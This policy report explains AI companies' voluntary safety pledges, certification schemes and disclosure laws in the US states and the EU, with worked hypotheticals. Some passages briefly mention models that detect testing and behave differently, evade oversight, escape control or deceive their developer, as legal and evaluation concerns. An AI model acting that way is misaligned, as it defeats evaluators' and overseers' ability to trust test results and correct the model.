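# Corporate pledges to certify AI systems, disclose their risks and license them responsibly, and what the pledges have delivered

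## The main pledges and the terms they use

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have promised governments that they will test those systems for dangerous abilities, report what they find, and hold back any system whose risks they cannot control. These promises are called voluntary commitments, or pledges, because no statute requires companies to make them. The first of the two main sets came in 2023, when the White House obtained eight promises from 15 companies. Apple signed a year later. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained the second set, on severe risks, from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. Companies have also signed narrower pledges, such as a 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections.

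A company does nearly all of this testing and restraining on its own premises, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it has done what it promised. Within days of the first signing, Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that he wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met a commitment. He thought there was a large gap between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to reduce the risk, especially in security. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody had created a way to monitor the promises or inform the public about them.

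### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in July 2023 but no longer is. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model. They are stored in a file of billions or even trillions of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. According to Paul Scharre, also writing for CNAS, an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared online within a day.

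*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The developer can report the results in a *system card* (some companies call it a model card), which describes one model's capabilities, tests and risks. The card for a new chatbot might list the attacks testers tried, the languages it answers poorly in, and the uses the developer advises against.

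A *safety framework* is a company's standing policy for its models, stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023, is an example. Each framework needs *thresholds*, the levels of capability or risk at which the company must take the action it has stated. For example, a company might decide not to release a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has added safeguards that work. The law firm Freshfields recorded in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that the severe risks governments had in mind at Seoul included help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight.

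### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) on 21 July 2023. It groups eight promises under three headings.

- Safety: the companies will red-team their models, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. Red-teaming is to cover weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
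- Security: they will guard unreleased weights against thieves and disloyal staff, and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Trust: they will mark AI-made audio and images, publish a report on every significant new model, study risks to society such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises vary widely in precision. A report on a new model must include the safety evaluations, important limitations and results of adversarial testing, so a reader can check for them. The companies also promised to advance privacy and protect children, but without specifics that a reader could check. Wang and colleagues concluded that the White House never stated what conduct would be enough.

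Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple's signing in July 2024, recorded in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), brought the total to 16.

The promises cover less than the announcements suggested. In the White House's fact sheet for the September round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing "their AI systems" before release, with no exceptions listed. Under the July text, promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2). A company could release a model exactly as capable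 as GPT-4 without having to red-team it or report on it, a limit Fist pointed out at the time.

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September signatories' promises apply instead to models more powerful than the company's own current best. This makes sense for a firm like Salesforce, whose models might never overtake the industry's leaders and so never fall within the July scope. The drafters did not define "current" in either version. If it means 2023, almost every flagship model on sale today is in scope. If it means the day of each release, a cheaper model that a company launches after its flagship is out of scope, even if it is highly capable.

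The September wording is also softer in places. Red-teamers have to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to the model's capabilities and use, and information sharing must respect privacy law and contracts. In both texts, the companies say they intend to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine were already on the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other seven: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. With them, the pledge reached developers in China, the Gulf, South Korea and France.

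All 16 affirmed a list of practices that closely follows the eight White House promises. What they added concerns severe risks. In the text, of which the policy archive AGORA keeps a copy under the title AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertakes to:

- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
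- not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds;
- be transparent in public about how it carries out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

In the Seoul pledge, "frontier" includes models that match the most advanced ones, so it would cover a hypothetical model that matched GPT-4. Companies may draw on outside evaluations and should take advice on thresholds from trusted parties such as their home governments. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons.

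The frameworks were due by the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025. On 7 February, the week before the summit, the UK government added new names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20. If the original deadline applied to these four, they had only days to meet it.

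### Certify, disclose, license

An assessor certifies a system by stating in writing that it meets a named standard. Disclosure means that a developer tells users, the public, governments or other developers about a system and its risks. Licensing can mean either that a state requires companies to get its permission before they develop or release a system, or that a developer sets contract terms for others who use its model. The table sorts both sets of promises into these categories.

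| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Certify** | No certificate. Nearest: red-teaming with independent experts; work on shared standards | No certificate. Nearest: taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| **Disclose** | Reports on significant new models; red-teaming procedures; information on risks for companies and governments; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; marks on AI-made audio and images | A safety framework; thresholds and the reasons for them; a public account of implementation; more detail for trusted parties; whether and how outsiders take part; reasons for any change |
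| **License** | No state permission and no terms of use. Nearest: protection of unreleased weights | No state permission and no terms of use. Nearest: the company's own promise not to develop or deploy above its thresholds |
| **None of these** | Research on risks to society; AI for society's greatest problems | Investment in risk assessment; internal roles and resources |

Most of the table concerns disclosure. Four of the eight White House promises mainly commit companies to sharing information, and the red-teaming promise also commits them to publishing their procedures. Even the Seoul signatories' promise of restraint takes the form of a document they agreed to publish.

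The pledges contain little about certification. Claims Journal (2023), an insurance trade publication, reported in July 2023 that some of the White House promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. At Seoul the companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking adherence, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so. The main exception is the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised to use an independent auditor or evaluator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since accepted a date of 31 December 2026 for this.

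On licensing, no signatory of either set of pledges agreed to seek a public authority's permission or to write any particular condition into its contracts with users. The White House fact sheets have one line on the release of weights, which should happen only when the company intends it and has considered the security risks. Scharre called that line "a gaping hole", because once a company deliberately publishes weights, anyone less careful can remove the safeguards. The Seoul promise not to deploy is stronger, but each company decides for itself whether it may deploy.

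### Kept, kept in form, changed, broken

A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as patchy. That may well be fair, but the word can cover four different outcomes.

One possible outcome is that a company *kept* its promise. For example, by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models for risk assessment. Wang and colleagues accepted this as information sharing with government and found no other signatory that had done as much.

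A company may also have kept a promise *in form only*. All 16 White House signatories could claim to have joined a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium that the same institute ran, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that members shared information about risks there. Their study also gave 14 companies full scores on the promise to mark AI-made audio and images, although half of the 16 signatories made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

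Companies can also change a promise before it falls due. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Under the Seoul text a company may revise its approach if it publishes its reasons, so a revision is not automatically a breach. But a promise to stop at a threshold does not restrain a company that moves the threshold when a model comes close to it. To detect this, an outsider needs the old text, the new text and the date the old one would have taken effect.

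Finally, a company may have *broken* its promise, which can be hard to establish. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Those three may have broken their promise or merely been late, depending on what they had released in the meantime and exactly what they had agreed to.

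A company's silence about a pledge does not fall under any of these headings. Apart from the reports on new models, the White House signatories did not promise to publish proof of what they did, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may be keeping all its pledges without publishing any evidence. It may have a good reason not to publish details of how it secures its model weights, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker.

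### Would the company have done it anyway?

Companies may have kept some promises in full without changing what they did. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in 2023 that the companies already red-teamed their models before release and that several already published some information about them. Developers also have their own reason to protect model weights, since Fist put the cost of training a frontier system at tens of millions of dollars. The same doubt applies to the Seoul promises. The UK government announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI had adopted its own the year before. The security firm NCC Group judged in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* that the outcomes matched what most frontier companies were already doing.

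After a year, journalists at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what had changed. They found more red-teaming and watermarking, but according to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), it was "not clear what the commitments have changed". Wang and colleagues also had difficulty telling whether the pledges had changed company behavior. In their study, the July 2023 signatories did better than the September group. They guess that the early signers' business practices fitted the promises better, which would not show that the promises had changed those practices.

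The most convincing evidence that a pledge had an effect would be a practice that began after a company signed, required it to give something up, and did not appear at comparable companies that had not signed. This comparison is difficult because so few comparable companies stayed out. Fist reckoned that the first seven signatories already included most of the developers able to build a frontier system. Wang and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy, in which each company would report, six months after signing, what it had done about each promise, so that readers could see whether its practices had changed.

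A pledge that only records existing practice can still be useful. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. Even if a company changed nothing when it signed, the public can judge it against its written promise if it later wants to stop.

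## What a duty to certify AI systems would require

Although the AI pledges require no certificates, governments require them in many other industries. In the EU, for example, a manufacturer cannot sell a pacemaker until an outside body has examined its design and the firm's quality controls. A comparable duty for AI would need a standard, an accredited assessor, evidence, a decision, later checks and a way to withdraw the certificate. Each of these is difficult to apply to AI.

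### From the standard to the withdrawal

A standard has to be precise enough that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict on the same system. Few AI standards are nearly that precise. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set out duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and left the technical detail to standards bodies, which then fell behind schedule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed those duties and lists the late standards among the reasons. Because the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, an assessor who checked two companies' models for help with biological weapons might have to apply a different limit to each.

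Assessors must be skilled and independent, and national accreditation bodies usually check that they are, examining certifiers much as certifiers examine companies. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them, so a skilled assessor may not be independent. Europe's national arrangements for assessment are also behind schedule. As a stopgap, the EU is letting bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

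Evidence can come from documents, interviews, inspections or tests of the model itself. Tests are the most direct evidence about a model, but they are hard to interpret. If testers fail to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot, the model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. A later user with better software tools may get the instructions. Developers have also found that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

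The assessor then has to decide whether the system passes. A toaster's casing either stays below a temperature limit or does not, but a chatbot might refuse 9,999 of every 10,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. Whether that is good enough depends on how many people ask, since a million such requests would produce 100 harmful answers. The certificate also has to state the model version, safeguards and use it covers, because the verdict may not hold for any other combination.

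Later checks matter more for AI than for household appliances because developers keep changing their AI products. They retrain models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, sometimes within weeks of release. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and documented it at the first assessment. This exception suits a system that keeps learning within known limits, but it is less help when a system gains an ability that nobody predicted.

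Finally, the assessor must be able to withdraw the certificate, and the withdrawal must have some effect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut off access quickly. If it has published the weights, however, it cannot get the copies back, so withdrawing the certificate only warns people who check.

### Products, management processes and assessors

A certificate can cover a product, a company's management process or an assessor, and buyers can easily confuse the three. For a product certificate, an assessor checks a particular version of a system against technical requirements. For a management certificate, it examines how a company organises its work. An assessor's accreditation covers only its competence and independence.

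ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known certificate among AI developers, covers how a company manages AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write voluntary standards for industry, published the standard in December 2023. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, act on what it finds, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers. The company chooses which apply and must justify leaving any out. An outside certifier reads the documents and checks that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

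Amazon's cloud division announced its certificate in November 2024, covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, and Microsoft followed that year with one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Each certificate covers only the services or activities listed in its scope statement, which may not include everything the company does.

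ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit what a model may be able to do or prescribe tests for dangerous abilities. Each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two certified developers could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing the same dangerous model and both keep their certificates, provided each followed its documented process. A certificate is useful to a buyer because it shows that an outsider has checked the supplier's process for managing AI risks, but it does not assess any particular model.

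### Conformity assessment in the EU

The AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to certify AI. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Depending on the system, the provider either does the assessment itself or must use a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.

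| Type of AI | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, except biometric ones | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as some face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
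| General-purpose models | Nobody; separate duties apply | 2 August 2025 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses of stand-alone systems. Of these systems, only biometric ones currently involve notified bodies. A company that sells hiring software can assess it without outside review, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. The mark therefore does not necessarily mean that an outsider has assessed the system. Including AI in a regulated product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body either. The manufacturer can still rely on official standards instead where the product law allows it.

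The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before its duties begin can keep selling that model without new certification until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without the assessment that an identical tool launched in January 2028 would need.

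This procedure tests whether a system is fit for its intended purpose, so it does not cover general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. The same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or look for flaws in a bank's software. The Act requires developers to document these models. Developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission supervises these duties. Developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

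A high-risk system built on a general-purpose model still needs a conformity assessment. The Commission is responsible for that assessment if the system requires an outside assessor and falls under the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. EU law can therefore require an outside assessment of a face recognition system, but it does not require frontier models to be certified as unable to help someone make a biological weapon.

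### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois has gone further on frontier models than any other American state. California and New York already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires an annual outside audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and on reports about new models. The auditor and developer may not have a financial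 interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

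A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company in scope, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A bad audit report does not in itself stop a company from releasing anything. The audit also does not test how safe the models are. The Act requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds but sets none itself, so a company with lax thresholds could comply in full.

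California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, the same day AB 1405 became law. Under SB 813, as published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend a designation, such as for a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse. Each designated organisation will report annually on its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence.

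No developer has to take part in the scheme created by California's SB 813, which a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes as a voluntary framework. Its main legal effect on developers would come in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Earlier versions of the bill gave certification far more weight. One made it a defence against liability, and a later one made it grounds for presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version also describes two levels of standard for AI systems, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law leaves out both levels and requires the agency to consult working groups on identifying standards.

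AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the internal AI controls needed to comply with state law must first join a public register. Auditors need only supply information, such as their credentials and operating procedures, to join, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse the auditors it lists.

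Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject while at the client within the past 12 months, and staff may not seek a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the rules would also have barred auditors from working for the client for a year after the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general.

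The two states' timelines are poorly aligned. Illinois's audits begin a year before California's registration duty, on the deadline for California to finish its criteria for expert auditors. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but names no body to approve them, so for the first audits, developers will have to judge whether the auditors they are paying are competent enough.

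### Certified in January, a new model in March

Suppose a bank uses an AI coding assistant. In January the developer holds a product certificate for its current model and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company, both from an accredited certifier. In March the developer replaces the model with one that can find flaws in software and break into networks without human help. The assistant keeps its name, so the bank's staff may not notice the change.

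The product certificate covers only the January model. The bank can tell that nobody has certified the new model if the certificate gives a version number, but may assume that the certificate still applies if it gives only the brand name. The bank could stay on the old version, which is still certified, but only if the developer continues to offer it.

The management certificate is still valid in March, because a new model does not cancel it. The bank can infer from the certificate that the developer should have assessed the new model's risks before release, but it cannot tell whether the developer found the hacking ability or, if so, what the developer decided. The next annual audit may be ten months away, and auditors examine a sample of a company's records, which might not include this model's.

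Accreditation only gives the bank a reason to trust the January certificates. The accreditation body has no reason to act in March, because the certifier did nothing wrong.

Illinois's disclosure rules would help the bank sooner than its audit rules would. A large developer would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it released the new model, but the auditor's verdict on those assessments could come many months later. A certifier could narrow the gap by making a product certificate lapse whenever the developer changes the model or finds a new dangerous ability in it, though the developer would have to look for such abilities and report them honestly.

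### Informing buyers or rewarding paperwork

Economists have a standard argument for certification. In 1970 George Akerlof showed that when buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad, they will pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. Similarly, a bank buying an AI model cannot easily test it for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. A developer that has spent heavily on preventing such failures cannot prove it, so it may not recover the cost. A credible certificate would let the developer charge for the extra safety and spare thousands of buyers from each having to investigate.

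The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for the outside audits promised in the White House accord of September 2026. It says that expert auditors can assure the public that developers are taking care, and that the auditors' work will later help courts tell negligence from an accident. It prefers this to having the government license the auditors. But the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence and does not require companies to publish the results. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

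The argument about buyers also leaves out harm to people who are not the developer's customers. A biological weapon would mostly kill such people, and a customer who wants the most capable model has little reason to pay for their safety. Severe risks are therefore a better argument for a legal duty than for a voluntary certificate that buyers may not ask for.

Critics object that certification rewards companies for good paperwork. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, for example, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants themselves, though they had to act on any sign that something was wrong. An auditor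 who compares an AI company's records with its safety framework could similarly miss a dangerous model.

One reply is that paperwork can bind a company. Illinois can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives those frameworks some legal force. Another is that rules can require assessors to look beyond the documents. After the PIP scandal, the EU made unannounced visits compulsory for many medical devices. The equivalent for AI would be for assessors to check the version customers use with tests the developer has not seen. AB 1405 takes the smaller step of requiring auditors to list what they could not examine. A reader could then tell if an audit had covered only documents, although the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client.

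These replies are persuasive only if assessors have a reason to be strict, which depends partly on a certificate's legal effect. Developers would have a strong motive to look for a lenient assessor if a certificate protected them from lawsuits, but fewer would pay for a voluntary one if it carried no weight in court. The Cato Institute complains that the September accord leaves open whether a good audit protects a company from government action. Under California's rule, an audit is relevant but not conclusive, so judges and juries decide how much weight to give it.

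## What a duty to disclose risks would require

Disclosure gives readers the developer's own account of a system and lets them judge the system for themselves, whereas a certificate gives them an assessor's verdict. Most of what companies promised in 2023 and 2024 was disclosure, and California, New York and the EU have since made parts of it law. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what developers must disclose, to whom and when, and how readers can know that the account is true.

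### What, to whom, when and with what proof

Suppose a chatbot might help someone make a nerve agent. Its developer could disclose a capability (the model can plan the synthesis), a test result (say, 12 of 40 novices produced a workable plan with the model and 3 of 40 without it), a safeguard (a filter blocks such requests) or an incident (a user got past the filter in May). Each is hard to judge alone. The test result may alarm a reader who doesn't know about the filter, and readers can't judge the filter without knowing what happened when people attacked it.

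Each recipient can use these facts differently. The public can compare companies. A regulator can keep the facts confidential and may have the power to intervene. Other developers can check their own models for the same weakness, and customers can decide what not to build with the model.

Earlier disclosure gives a government more warning but less information. Before training, a developer can say how much computing power it plans to use, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. At release, the developer has test results, but it has usually already decided to sell the model. Its staff may also have been using the finished model for months, during which a thief could have stolen it or the model could have done damage inside the company. After an incident, the facts are needed urgently but are still incomplete, so California and New York both let a developer amend its first report.

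Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) distinguishes formal reporting from other corporate communication by principles such as consistency, comparability and verifiability. A company that writes only that its model did well in safety tests satisfies none of them. Lawmakers can require more in several ways. California and New York penalise large developers for materially false or misleading statements, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois also requires an outside auditor. The European Commission can demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

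### Three legal regimes

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes brought it close to SB 53, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Long passages of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match SB 53 almost word for word.

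The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, details these duties. A company may refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, but must then find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
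|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| **Who** | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations; only those with group revenue above $500 million owe the risk documents | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; duties on severe risks apply to the most powerful, which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
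| **Documents** | Public safety framework; public report on each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; public summary of training data. Under the Code: safety framework and Model Report for the Commission's AI Office |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
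| **Employees who report** | Ban on retaliation against staff who handle severe risks; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No rules in the Act; the state's general whistleblower law applies | EU whistleblower directive; Code signatories promise protections too |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

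Under the two state laws, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue falls below the revenue line for large developers. It must publish a report on each new model, but the report need only cover such matters as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The developer does not have to publish anything about whether the model helps people make weapons. It must report serious incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so. The EU has no revenue test, and its computing threshold is a tenth of theirs.

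A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. Both state laws require the company to follow its framework. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The Seoul pledge set no such deadline. However, the state laws still allow a company to raise a threshold just before a model would cross it.

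The laws cover fewer subjects than the White House pledges, which also covered bias and privacy. In California and New York, the risk documents deal only with *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

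The deadlines for reporting an incident also start at different moments. California allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe so, which means a company cannot wait until its own investigation ends. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives European deadlines of two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident open.

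California has the most detailed rules on employees who report risks, but they cover only the small group of staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They protect reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public.

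A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of €300 million, but in California the most it could pay for one violation is $1 million.

### A test finds that a model helps with a nerve agent

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue and has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On 1 March 2027 its testers find that the model gives novices material help in making a nerve agent. The company has signed the European Code, and it plans to release the model on 1 June in California, New York and the EU.

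On 1 March it does not have to report the finding to anyone, because a worrying test result is not a reportable incident under either state law or the AI Act. Both state laws define a *critical safety incident* as death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm.

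Between March and June, the company's engineers use the model for their own work. Every three months the company must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services and to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The company may choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the office has to agree to one. The nerve agent finding might not appear in either summary, because the company could argue that the danger comes from future customers and not from its own engineers. The European Commission should already know that the model exists, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold, but that notice is about the model's size.

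The company must publish the finding when it releases the model. By 1 June it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. These can go in a system card. Selling access to a dozen chosen customers would count as a release, but giving outside testers access would not. In Europe the company must send the AI Office a Model Report before putting the model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks, what it did about them, how the model behaves and what external evaluators did. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to information about its capabilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the report if that is necessary to assess or reduce severe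 risks.

The American reports could omit the finding if the help fell short of "expert-level" or the same information was publicly accessible elsewhere, because the help would then fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If the company cancelled the release, neither state would require it to tell the public anything. If the testers had made their discovery on 1 July, a month after launch, the company would not have to publish a new report until it released another model or substantially modified this one, unless its own framework promised something sooner. But it could not keep claiming that the model gave no such help. Signatories of the European Code must update the Model Report as risks change.

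Now suppose that a customer gets past the safeguards in August and poisons three people, who die. Under the Code, the developer has ten days to report the deaths to the AI Office if the developer knows or reasonably suspects that the model contributed. It is doubtful that California or New York would require a report, because the model was not stolen and did not escape anyone's control, and three deaths are far below the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the poisoning was still harm from a risk that might have killed more than 50, and the statutes do not settle whether that argument is correct.

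### The G7's voluntary questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 kinds of action for them to take, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-made content. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a reporting framework for companies to describe how they follow the code.

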